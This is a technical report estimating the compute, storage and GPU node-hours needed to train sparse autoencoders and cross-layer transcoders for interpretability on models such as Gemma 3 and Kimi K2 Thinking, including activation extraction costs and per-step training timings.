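6 × 10^12 parameters × 8 × 10^9 tokens = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 17,000 to 170,000 Frontier node-hours, slightly less than the first suite. This estimate is probably too low, for the same reason that the first suite's headline figures were misleading. One autoencoder for each combination of site, layer and width would have an estimated 1.03 trillion parameters in total, consistent with the reported "over 1 trillion". But the Google DeepMind interpretability team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that each site has four networks per layer, two for each width, not counting the transcoders.

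The table counts all the single-layer networks for the pretrained models, using the depths and activation lengths in Gemma 3's public configuration files. The parameter counts are estimates.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Residual stream length | Parameters in single-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 0.12 trillion |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 0.24 trillion |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 0.63 trillion |
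| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 1.30 trillion |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 2.12 trillion |
| **Total** | **188** | | **4.4 trillion** |

There are about 4,700 of these networks, and the ones trained on the 27B model have nearly half of the parameters. Training each network on 8 billion tokens takes 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, over three times the total for the first suite. If the team again trained the million-latent networks on twice as many tokens and the narrowest ones on half as many, the total would rise by about 5%.

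The assumption of 8 billion tokens looks reasonable given the reported 110 PB of storage. Each token produces about 2.5 million numbers across the five models, counting the three autoencoder sites and the MLP inputs that the transcoders read. At 32 bits per number, that is 10 MB per token, or 80 PB for 8 billion tokens. The reported 110 PB would hold 11 billion tokens, or 8 billion plus a buffer and some activations from the instruction-tuned models. If the team stored its activations in 16 bits, however, there could be twice as many tokens.

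Extracting activations adds little compute because thousands of networks share the same pass. Running 8 billion tokens through all five models takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.3% of the training compute.

### Finetuned versions

Every network in the release has a second version for the instruction-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues made these versions by continuing to train the pretrained model's finished autoencoders on chat data, which consists of user prompts from public datasets and replies generated by the Gemma models.

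The length of this second stage is not public. It would add 10% to the total if it used a tenth as many tokens as the first stage, and double the total if it used the same number. The shorter length is more likely, because the same team's finetuning in an earlier Gemma 2 experiment was short compared with the original training.

The team also finetuned a few networks end to end. This method puts the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the language model and trains the autoencoder to keep the model's predictions unchanged, so the language model has to run during training. A forward pass through the 27B model takes about 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, three times what it takes to train a 262K-wide autoencoder on its residual stream, and the backward pass adds still more. The method is therefore poorly suited to a whole suite, but a short run on selected networks would add little to the total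 compute.

### Why a dictionary would span layers

A language model often carries a concept through many layers, or builds it up over several, so autoencoders trained separately on each layer learn a similar latent at each one. In circuit analysis, researchers trace how latents influence each other as the model produces an answer, and they represent the result as an attribution graph, with latents as nodes and influences as edges. Duplicated latents make these graphs larger and harder to read.

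A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, so one latent can represent a concept across all of them. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders cover four layers of each model. Each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones in the set, so later layers cannot influence the reconstruction of earlier ones.

A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the computation inside the model. Each latent reads the residual stream just before the MLP block at its own layer, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. With a^k for the latents at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

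ŷ^l = W_dec^(1→l) a^1 + W_dec^(2→l) a^2 + … + W_dec^(l→l) a^l

A cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A model with L layers therefore needs L encoder matrices and L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices, while one ordinary transcoder per layer needs L of each. With the same number of latents at every layer, the cross-layer version has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters, and dense training compute grows in proportion.

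| Model | Layers | Decoder matrices | Parameters relative to one transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 171 | 5 times |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 351 | 7 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 1,953 | 16 times |

A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 27B with 262,144 latents at every layer would have 2.8 trillion parameters. Training it densely on 8 billion tokens would take an estimated 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used for all the single-layer networks in the release. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

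### Three ways to reduce the cost

Sparse kernels, which skip the inactive latents, save far more compute here than they do for a single-layer autoencoder. Only the encoder's forward pass stays dense, and its FLOP count grows with L, not L². For the 27B example, that pass would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a hundredth of the dense total.

McDougall and colleagues credit sparse kernels with making the compute of their multi-layer models grow roughly in line with the number of layers. According to their appendix, they followed the usual procedure for these models, training them with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for a whole batch of tokens, and then converting them to JumpReLU by giving each latent a threshold, although in their own post they describe training every network with the JumpReLU penalty. For the single-layer models, which used JumpReLU from the start, they found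 no benefit in sparse kernels at their scale, so the 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP figure remains a dense estimate. The training method for the multi-layer models matters little for the budget, because these crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders have only about 6% as many parameters as the single-layer networks, if their listed widths are totals over all layers.

In the ByteDance experiments, a cross-layer transcoder trained with BatchTopK left 27.0% of the variance unexplained during training and 29.0% once thresholds replaced the BatchTopK selection. The thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents. ByteDance's own method keeps a fixed total of 360 latents per token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B but lets the number per layer vary. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 latents each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. This method needs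 no thresholds and left 27.1% of the variance unexplained.

Sparse kernels do not shrink the weights, so the parameter count still grows with L². The 27B example would need about 45 TB for its weights, gradients and Adam's running averages, equivalent to the GPU memory of 89 Frontier nodes. McDougall and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the decoder across many chips, each holding a share of the latents. Each chip selects its own share of active latents, so latents on different chips never compete to be active. The team considered letting them compete, which would have required many more memory look-ups.

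The team also started the multi-layer models from finished single-layer ones, which train faster and are easier to spread over many chips. Joining the single-layer dictionaries together produced duplicates, so the team went through the layers in order, picking latents from each and excluding the latents in later layers that most resembled those already picked. Training then began with many active latents per token, and the team reduced the number to the target over 50,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens at their batch size. For one crosscoder, most decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer runs. McDougall and colleagues do not report how much compute this saved.

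### Anthropic's estimates for open models

Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders for its own models and estimated the compute needed to train them on Gemma 2. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) puts training 2 million latents on the 2B model with 1 billion tokens at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training 5 million latents on the 9B model with 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3,844 H100-hours. Both figures in hours assume that the GPU reaches half its peak speed.

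The first figure is about 140 to 1,400 Frontier node-hours, and the second is 2,500 to 25,000. The rule 6 × parameters × tokens reproduces both figures to within about 5%, so they are estimates for dense training. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented sparse kernels. They note that JumpReLU's training method also sends gradients to inactive latents, which is an obstacle to using sparse kernels, though they think this may not matter.

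Anthropic's largest reported run for a dictionary that spans layers was on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million latents and about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth or activation length. If they were the same as Gemma 2 9B's, training that one dictionary would have taken about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as all of Gemma Scope 2.

Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders strain the network more than the GPUs. For the same arithmetic per GPU, they send L times as much data as ordinary transcoders, because the GPUs must sum their partial predictions for every layer. On Frontier, the 9B example would need about 13 nodes just to hold its weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. With 25 nodes at the fast rate, dense training would process about 8,000 tokens per second, and each node would exchange about 5 GB/s, far below its limit of 100 GB/s. With sparse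 kernels, the same nodes could in theory process 540,000 tokens per second, but that would require more than 300 GB/s per node, so the network would limit the speed.

A possible solution, which Anthropic had not built, is to give each GPU a slice of the output instead of a share of the decoder's latents. The GPUs would then exchange only the active latents, a few hundred numbers per token.

Measured speed-ups from sparse decoding are much smaller than the estimated reductions in FLOP. For ByteDance's transcoder, which has 32,768 latents at each of 36 layers, sparse decoding cuts FLOP by an estimated factor of 58 but makes the measured training step only 2.9 times faster.

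### Smaller suites

The best-documented run outside the large laboratories is from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s.

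That network has about 20 billion parameters, so dense training would take 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 13 to 130 Frontier node-hours. The measured time of 136 H100-hours gives a firmer figure. Anthropic's estimates imply a peak of about 1,000 TFLOP/s per H100, so the run achieved under 8% of the GPUs' peak. At the same share of peak, it would take about 90 node-hours on Frontier. This is well towards the slow end of the conversion band, so budgets that use the fast rate may be too low.

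Draye and colleagues also used sparse decoding, but only after the first third of training. With a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding once fewer than about 100 latents were active per token, and their run used dense decoding until it reached that point. A TopK network could use sparse decoding from the first step.

Storing the activations in 8 bits with compression reduced the data from about 20 TB to 4 TB. Lower precision would also shrink a 110 PB archive, but here it introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations. The transcoders leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, so if the two figures can be compared directly, the storage error is large.

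Other groups have published partial figures:

| Suite | Networks | Tokens | Training FLOP (estimates) | Frontier node-hours (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, Llama 3.2 1B | 300 million | 3.7 × 10^19 | 13 to 130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B transcoders | 32, with 131,072 latents | 10 billion, four times over | 8.2 × 10^21 | 2,900 to 29,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | 544 autoencoders on 7 models | 8 billion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4,300 to 43,000 |
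| Gemma Scope 2 | about 4,700, pretrained models only | 8 billion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^23 | 75,000 to 750,000 |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models. The Llama transcoders come from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), whose training set-up was four passes through 10 billion tokens, but the loss stopped improving after about 4,000 steps. If the batch size of 4,096 counts tokens, that is only 16 million tokens, and a run that stopped there would have used between 1 and 12 node-hours. A flat loss does not show that training is complete, since rare latents contribute little to it and need many tokens to learn. But the full run would be more than 2,000 times as long, and a much shorter one might have given most of the benefit.

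In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the final training runs used less than a sixth of the project's compute. These runs produced five sets of transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B and took about 140 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Training runs and sweeps on single layers took another 525 to 650 hours, and evaluations took about 230. A request for node-hours based on the final runs alone would therefore have been far too small.

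### Are large suites worth it?

The strongest criticism of large autoencoder suites comes from the team that built Gemma Scope. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chat model. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

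The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training set. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Finetuning the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that the task needed.

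A probe takes much less compute than a sparse autoencoder. On Gemma 2 9B, where Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results, a probe has about 3,600 weights and the 131K-wide autoencoder has 940 million.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, a difference the team could then correct. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well.

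Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in autoencoders, and moved their research to other areas. They still expected autoencoders to help with unexplained model behaviour, and suggested looking for training methods that use much less compute, even if some quality was lost.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If this carries over to real models, a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that extra compute has produced better latents. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. These shortcuts give the right output but misrepresent how the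 model computes it, and the usual sparsity penalties can encourage them.

Google DeepMind released a larger suite nine months after Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper, although its interpretability team had given basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. The team acknowledges this in its post and presents the suite as a tool for others. McDougall and colleagues say they were encouraged by good research that used the first suite and want to make circuit analysis possible for outsiders. According to the announcement, some behaviours appear only in larger models, which is a reason to cover the 27B model, the part of the suite that took the most compute.

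These reasons are compatible with the negative results. A probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to find, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody thought to label, as it did with the formatting problem. Qwen-Scope describes another example, in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. This is a single case with no comparison to a simpler method.

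The argument about compute also looks different for a public suite, because only the developer has to train the autoencoders. A researcher who uses a 262K-wide autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B needs to run only its encoder, which takes about 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 5% of the compute needed to run the model. Whether the original 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training was worthwhile depends on what those researchers find. McDougall and colleagues list tests against simple baselines among the open problems they hope the suite will help settle.

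## Reading activations out of Kimi K2 Thinking

Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Gemma Scope 2, fits in the memory of a single GPU. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and needs several GPUs to run. The best public account of recording activations at that scale is *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had already trained autoencoders on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, as described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

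Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits how fast a language model can write text, but Goodfire's throughput in the Kimi run shows that this limit does not apply when the model only reads existing text. *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Georgiou, 2026) makes the common claim that the limit applies to running language models in general. If it applied to extraction, the fast end of the conversion band would be far out of reach. Goodfire's GPUs still reached only about a tenth of their peak speed.

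### How Goodfire recorded 3 billion activations

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 384 small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them, so about 32 billion parameters are active for each token.

Goodfire split the model over eight GPUs and ran it on SGLang, an open-source server for running language models at high speed. It recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, fewer than were used to train any autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. At that rate, the job would take about 60 node-hours on Goodfire's hardware, or six hours on ten nodes. The compressed activations took about 33 TB, or 11 KB each. An uncompressed activation takes 14.3 KB in a 16-bit format, based on the activation length of 7,168 in Kimi K2's public configuration.

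According to Goodfire, a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same machines, at an estimated 500 tokens per second per node. The model does the same arithmetic per token either way, so the nearly thirtyfold difference comes entirely from software.

The optimisations that make an inference server fast also make its activations hard to record. SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long list of tokens and cuts long texts into chunks, so the activations of one document can arrive in several pieces mixed with those of other documents. Each GPU also holds only a slice of the weights, so Goodfire recorded just after the MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, by which point the GPUs have combined their partial results.

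Moving activations off the GPU was the main bottleneck the engineers designed around. A program that stops the model while it copies each activation to the host processor loses most of its speed. Their pipeline lets the model continue:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a buffer in its own memory, which is fast.
2. The server adds a short record to a queue, with the location of the copy, the text it came from and a signal for when the copy is complete.
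3. A separate thread waits for that signal and then moves the activation to the processor's memory.
4. Another thread sorts the activations back into their original texts, labels them with their positions, compresses them and writes them to disk.

At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces about 0.2 GB/s of activations per node before compression, while a single Frontier die can send 36 GB/s to its processor. Bandwidth is therefore sufficient, but the model could have to wait for each transfer, so a team on Frontier would need the same kind of pipeline.

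### Prefill and decode

Inference servers process text in two ways. Prefill handles text that already exists. Decode produces new text.

In prefill, the server knows every token in advance. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a layer can compute the activations of all tokens together. The program stacks T activations into a matrix and multiplies it by the layer's weights. It fetches each weight from memory once and uses it T times, with one multiplication and one addition each time. For 16-bit weights, which take two bytes, that gives

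arithmetic intensity ≈ 2T / 2 = T FLOP per byte

A Frontier die can do 120 BF16 floating-point operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, therefore becomes the limit at about 120 tokens per pass. For matrices the size of Kimi K2's experts, the threshold rises to about 130 when the memory traffic of the activations is included. Inference servers routinely process thousands of tokens per pass.

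In decode, the model cannot start on a token until it has generated the previous one. The server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass handles only the newest token of each sequence. For a single sequence, the program fetches every active weight to do one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is 1 FLOP per byte, and at that intensity a Frontier die could reach less than 1% of its BF16 peak. Generating many sequences at once can raise the intensity, because sequences that need the same weights can share a fetch.

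Measurements show that prefill is much faster than generation. In *LLM-Inference-Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia A100 GPU processed 14.6 times as many tokens per second with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens as with the lengths swapped. The output-heavy runs generated eight times as many tokens, so at a constant time per generated token the gap could be at most eightfold, even if prefill took no time. Generation must also have been slower per token in those runs.

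An autoencoder can train on activations from either prefill or decode, depending on the text. Web pages, books and stored conversations need only prefill. A reasoning model's chain of thought and its replies to users need decode at some point, as did the model-written replies on which Google DeepMind finetuned Gemma Scope 2. Goodfire generates such text beforehand, then runs the finished transcripts through the model in prefill. This makes recording the activations fast, but generating the text still takes compute.

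### What 14,000 tokens per second implies

Goodfire does not name its GPUs in its written account. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Goodfire's Mark Bissell said a later demonstration with the same family of models ran on a node with eight GPUs, apparently Nvidia H100s. Eight H100s have a combined peak memory bandwidth of about 27 TB/s. Kimi K2 Thinking stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so the active weights for one token occupy at least 16 GB.

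If the node had to read weights from memory separately for each token, it could process no more than about 1,700 tokens per second. Goodfire's rate was eight times that, or about six times the limit for a node with H200s, which have faster memory. Each read of the weights must therefore have served multiple tokens, which fits Goodfire's description of prefill as limited by arithmetic.

Arithmetic speed does not explain the rate either. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, 14,000 tokens per second require 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Eight H100s or H200s have a BF16 peak of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 11%, assuming that the server ran the whole model. Expert routing probably explains part of the low utilisation. Goodfire does not report the server's throughput without recording, so outsiders cannot tell how much recording slowed it down.

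### How expert routing lowers utilisation

A dense layer uses all its weights for every token. In Kimi K2, eight of 384 experts handle each token, so each expert receives one token in 48 on average, or about 171 tokens in a pass of 8,192.

An expert's matrices have 7,168 by 2,048 entries. In BF16, a dense layer with matrices of that size would do about 1,300 FLOP per byte on 8,192 tokens. An expert with 171 tokens does about 150, barely above the Frontier die's balance of 120. If the program splits every expert over eight dies, as tensor parallelism does, the figure drops to about 100, because each die still reads full-length activations but has only an eighth of the weights. These estimates assume that tokens are spread evenly across experts. In practice, routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, and the experts with fewer tokens do fewer FLOP per byte.

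The pass would need about 6,200 tokens to give each expert the 130 that a dense layer needs in total. Larger passes help but need more memory for activations. The server also has to sort the tokens by expert, run many small multiplications instead of a few large ones, and put the results back in order. Placing whole experts on different GPUs instead of splitting them avoids some of this overhead, but the server must then handle uneven loads. Chitty-Venkata and colleagues note that a GPU sits idle when none of its experts are active.

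Georgiou measured the throughput of two models with FP8 weights on the same server, which had eight AMD MI325X GPUs. The dense Llama 3.1 405B processed 15,944 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters, processed 15,343, although it needs only an eleventh of the arithmetic per token. Its utilisation was therefore about an eleventh of Llama's.

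Routing is unlikely to account for all of this difference. Georgiou warns that comparisons between his models also reflect differences in number format, optimised kernels and parallelism. The Llama figure is also suspiciously high, because it implies 12.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than the 10.5 × 10^15 that the eight GPUs can reach in 16-bit arithmetic. Faster FP8 arithmetic could explain this, but the server may also have reused stored results for repeated prompts.

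Georgiou's run of Kimi K2.5, a later model with the same number of experts and active parameters, is a more direct comparison. Four MI325X GPUs processed 7,327 tokens per second, an estimated 9% of their 16-bit peak. This is close to Goodfire's 11%, although the test mixed prompts, images and generated text, and AMD's fastest kernels did not work with the model.

### Prefill for 8 billion tokens on Frontier

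Suppose a team wants activations for 8 billion tokens, the usual number in Gemma Scope. With 32 billion active parameters, extraction takes

2 × 32 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 = 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP

Reading the activations would take about 190 Frontier node-hours at the fast end of the conversion band, and about 1,900 at 5% utilisation in BF16. At Goodfire's 11% utilisation, each node would process 2,700 tokens per second and the total would be about 820 node-hours. Both measurements on models of this design are near 10%, so 820 is a better basis for a budget than 190.

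Published measurements on Frontier's generation of GPUs are scarce. Chitty-Venkata and colleagues tested the MI250, a close relative of the MI250X, with vLLM, another open-source inference server. The MI250 was slightly slower than the A100 on models of about 7 billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, its throughput also fell once batches exceeded 32 sequences. They attribute the drop to a memory-management setting that made the GPU wait, so a better configuration might avoid it. These results give no reason to expect higher utilisation on Frontier than Goodfire achieved.

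The model has to fit in memory before its activations can be read. Georgiou found that Kimi K2.5 in its 4-bit format took up about 145 GiB on each of four GPUs, or 0.62 TB in total, so a copy would need two Frontier nodes. In BF16 it would need about 2 TB, or five nodes once the server's working memory is included. According to ALCF guidance, models with a few hundred billion parameters usually fit on one Aurora node at half precision, so Kimi K2 would have to span several nodes there as well.

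Splitting the model across nodes need not slow prefill much. If each node holds a consecutive group of layers, it sends one activation per token to the next node. At Goodfire's utilisation, five nodes sharing one copy of the model would together process about 13,500 tokens per second, so each link between nodes would carry about 190 MB/s, far below its 100 GB/s capacity.

Starting the server can take a noticeable share of a small node-hour budget. *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran language models on up to 256 nodes of Aurora. A 405-billion-parameter model took 31 to 38 minutes to start at every scale tested, mainly because each node had to load its share of the weights from disk. On 256 nodes, startup would use about 130 to 160 node-hours, nearly as many as the whole extraction at the fast rate. On 64 nodes, startup would use about 35 to 40 node-hours, and the extraction itself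 would take about 13 hours at Goodfire's utilisation.

The software that coordinates thousands of copies of a small model is a further obstacle. In the ExaServe tests, every node's front end looked up every copy of the model at start-up, which took 154 seconds on 64 nodes and 1,767 seconds on 256. The work grows with the square of the number of nodes, and an attempt with 512 nodes failed. Extraction needs no communication between groups of nodes, so independent groups, each with its own list of texts, would avoid the problem.

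### When the model writes the text

Memory bandwidth, which is 12.8 TB/s on a Frontier node, limits the decode rate. The 32 billion active weights take up 64 GB in BF16, so a node can generate at most 200 tokens per second if it reads them from memory separately for each token.

Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model much less than a dense one. Based on Kimi K2's configuration, an estimated 11 billion of the active parameters are the same for every token, and the other 21 billion belong to the chosen experts. When the server generates 64 sequences together, one read of the shared parameters serves all 64 tokens. But the 512 expert choices in each layer fall on an average of about 284 different experts, so most expert reads serve only one or two tokens. Batching therefore reduces the weights read per token by a factor of 2.7, compared with 64 in a dense model.

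The table shows the resulting bounds on Frontier. It assumes BF16 weights and evenly spread expert choices, and all figures are estimates.

| Sequences generated together | Weights read per token | Most tokens per second per node | Fewest node-hours for 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 GB | 200 | 11,100 |
| 64 | 24 GB | 540 | 4,100 |
| 256 | 8 GB | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 1,024 | 2 GB | 6,400 | 350 |

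The 4-bit version of the model would reduce the data read by up to a factor of four. But the table ignores each sequence's cache, which takes up memory and which the server must also read for every new token. Long reasoning traces have large caches, which limit how many sequences fit on a node.

Measurements on Aurora show how close real servers come to such bounds. Wang and colleagues ran twelve copies of Llama 3 8B on each node, one on each half of a GPU, with prompts of about 75 tokens and replies of 64. A node processed up to 8,800 prompt tokens and generated 7,600 new ones per second. In their 256-node run, the median time between consecutive tokens in a reply was 24 milliseconds.

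*Efficient LLM inference solution on Intel GPU* (2024) reports an effective memory bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s for one half of a GPU, so reading the model's 16 GB of weights takes 16 milliseconds, which is two-thirds of the gap. The arithmetic for the roughly 15 sequences in progress would take under a millisecond at the BF16 speed that Lockwood lists.

Results were similar for a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Wang and colleagues split over two nodes, using eight GPU halves on each. They measured 0.23 seconds between tokens with an average of 6.9 requests in progress, or about 30 generated tokens per second for the pair of nodes. Reading the weights would take about 0.1 seconds, and the arithmetic under 3 milliseconds.

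Generation therefore ran at about 45 to 65% of the speed that memory allows. If Frontier did the same, it would need 2,100 to 3,100 node-hours instead of 1,400 to generate 8 billion tokens, running 256 sequences at a time. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) also supports the idea that memory limits generation speed. Its throughput model, which uses a memory efficiency calibrated on earlier measurements, came within a factor of two of the measured output speed in 12 of 13 test cases on Nvidia hardware, most of them with mixture-of-experts models.

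Few projects would need the model to write all 8 billion tokens. If it wrote a tenth of them, generation would take 210 to 310 node-hours at the same speed, and prefill would still use most of the node-hours at Goodfire's utilisation. A team could avoid the second pass by recording activations during generation, but its recording code would have to work with the pre-recorded GPU programs that servers use to speed up decode. Goodfire left these programs out because it needed only prefill.

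### The width at which training takes over

For an activation length of 7,168, the break-even width is about 740,000 latents with dense training (P / 6n) and about 4.5 million with sparse kernels. Both figures assume that extraction and training run at the same speed and that extraction runs the whole model. Stopping at a middle layer would halve both widths.

Extraction and autoencoder training are unlikely to run at the same speed, because training consists mostly of large dense multiplications, without any expert routing. The table keeps training at the fast rate and varies the speed of extraction.

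| Source of the activations | Extraction, node-hours for 8 billion tokens | Break-even width, dense | Break-even width, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 50% utilisation | 190 | 740,000 | 4.5 million |
| Prefill, 11% | 820 | 3.3 million | 20 million |
| Prefill, 5% | 1,900 | 7.4 million | 45 million |
| Decode, 256 sequences, memory bound | 1,400 | 5.6 million | 33 million |

If training ran at the slow end of the band, all these widths would be a tenth as large.

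Goodfire does not give the width of the autoencoder it trained on its 3 billion activations. In the demonstration on the Latent Space podcast, the guests changed the model's style of speech with latent 43,205, so that autoencoder had at least about 43,000 latents. Dense training at that width takes 6% as much arithmetic as running the model.

On Frontier, training one autoencoder with 131,072 latents would take about 33 node-hours at the fast rate, compared with 820 for extracting the activations. Most of a budget for this model should therefore go to the inference server. The activations are also worth keeping, since 8 billion of them take up only about 115 TB at 16-bit precision, and each further autoencoder of that width would add 4% to the total node-hours.

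## One autoencoder training step on Frontier's GPUs

The estimate of 33 node-hours for training an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking is based on a Frontier GPU reaching half its BF16 peak, although servers running that kind of model reached only about a tenth of theirs. Whether autoencoder training can do better depends on what limits each part of a training step: arithmetic, memory, or the links between GPUs. This section uses the step that Lieberum and colleagues timed on TPUs, for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, as a test case. On Frontier's MI250X, arithmetic is by far the main limit on the matrix multiplications. The other parts of the step take about a seventh of its time on one die and almost a third on a full node. All timings for Frontier in this section are estimates.

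### The encoder's multiplication

The encoder multiplies a matrix of 131,072 by 3,584 weights by a batch of 4,096 activations:

2 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 4,096 = 3.8 × 10^12 FLOP

In FP32, the weights take up 1.88 GB, the activations 0.06 GB and the results 2.15 GB. If each number crosses between memory and chip once, the program moves 4.1 GB and does about 940 FLOP per byte, which is about thirty times the FP32 machine balance of a Frontier die. In BF16, every number takes half the bytes, so the intensity doubles to about 1,900 FLOP per byte, or sixteen times the die's BF16 balance.

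For a batch of B activations in FP32, the general formula is

arithmetic intensity = ½ ÷ (1/B + 1/M + 1/n)

Whether the multiplication is memory-bound depends mostly on the smallest of three numbers: the batch size, the activation length and the autoencoder's width. In a wide autoencoder, the smallest is either the batch size or the activation length. At an activation length of n = 3,584, the multiplication becomes memory-bound only when the batch falls below about 60 activations in FP32, or 125 in BF16.

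Real programs cannot move each number only once, because the matrices do not fit in the chip's cache. According to Smith and James, each die has 8 MB of L2 cache, while the encoder's weights alone take 1.88 GB. Programs usually compute the result in blocks instead. Suppose a program keeps the running totals for 1,024 latents and 1,024 activations in the cache, which takes 4 MB in FP32. It reads the matching weights and activations piece by piece, adds up the products, and writes the block out once. This does about 220 FLOP per byte in FP32 and 400 in BF16. The margin is smaller than if each number moved only once, but arithmetic speed is still the limit in both formats, even at the lower memory bandwidth that Papatheodore measured.

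The decoder's multiplication and the four in the backward pass have the same dimensions, so the same reasoning applies to every term in the 12Mn rule.

### The parts that wait for memory

After the multiplications, Adam updates every parameter. For each one, it reads the weight, the gradient and a running average of squared gradients, then writes back the weight and the average. This moves 20 bytes for about ten operations, or 0.5 FLOP per byte. Lieberum and colleagues set Adam's first averaging constant to zero, which makes the running average of gradients equal to the current gradient, so the program does not need to store it. With the usual settings, Adam would move 28 bytes per parameter.

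Gemma Scope's training added two more passes over the decoder, which together move another 9.4 GB. Before each update, the program removed the part of the gradient that would only lengthen a latent's direction. After the update, it rescaled every direction to length one.

The table gives the time for each part on one die and on a full node of eight. The times are estimates for multiplications running in BF16 at 75% of peak, a level Frontier reaches on a benchmark described below, and memory delivering 1.3 TB/s, about 80% of its peak. On the full node, each die holds an eighth of the latents and processes the whole batch.

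| Part of the step | One die | Eight dies |
|---|---|---|
| Six matrix multiplications | 161 ms | 20 ms |
| Adam update | 14 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Decoder projection and rescaling | 7 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Applying the thresholds to the latents | 3 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Copying the batch to the GPU | 2.3 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Adding up the partial reconstructions | none | 2.7 ms |
| **Total** | **188 ms** | **29 ms** |
| **Share of BF16 peak** | **64%** | **53%** |

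The estimate for eight dies is close to the 50.8% that Lieberum and colleagues reported for eight TPUs, which supports the 50% assumed for the fast end of the conversion band. This agreement depends on the 75% figure for the multiplications holding on Frontier.

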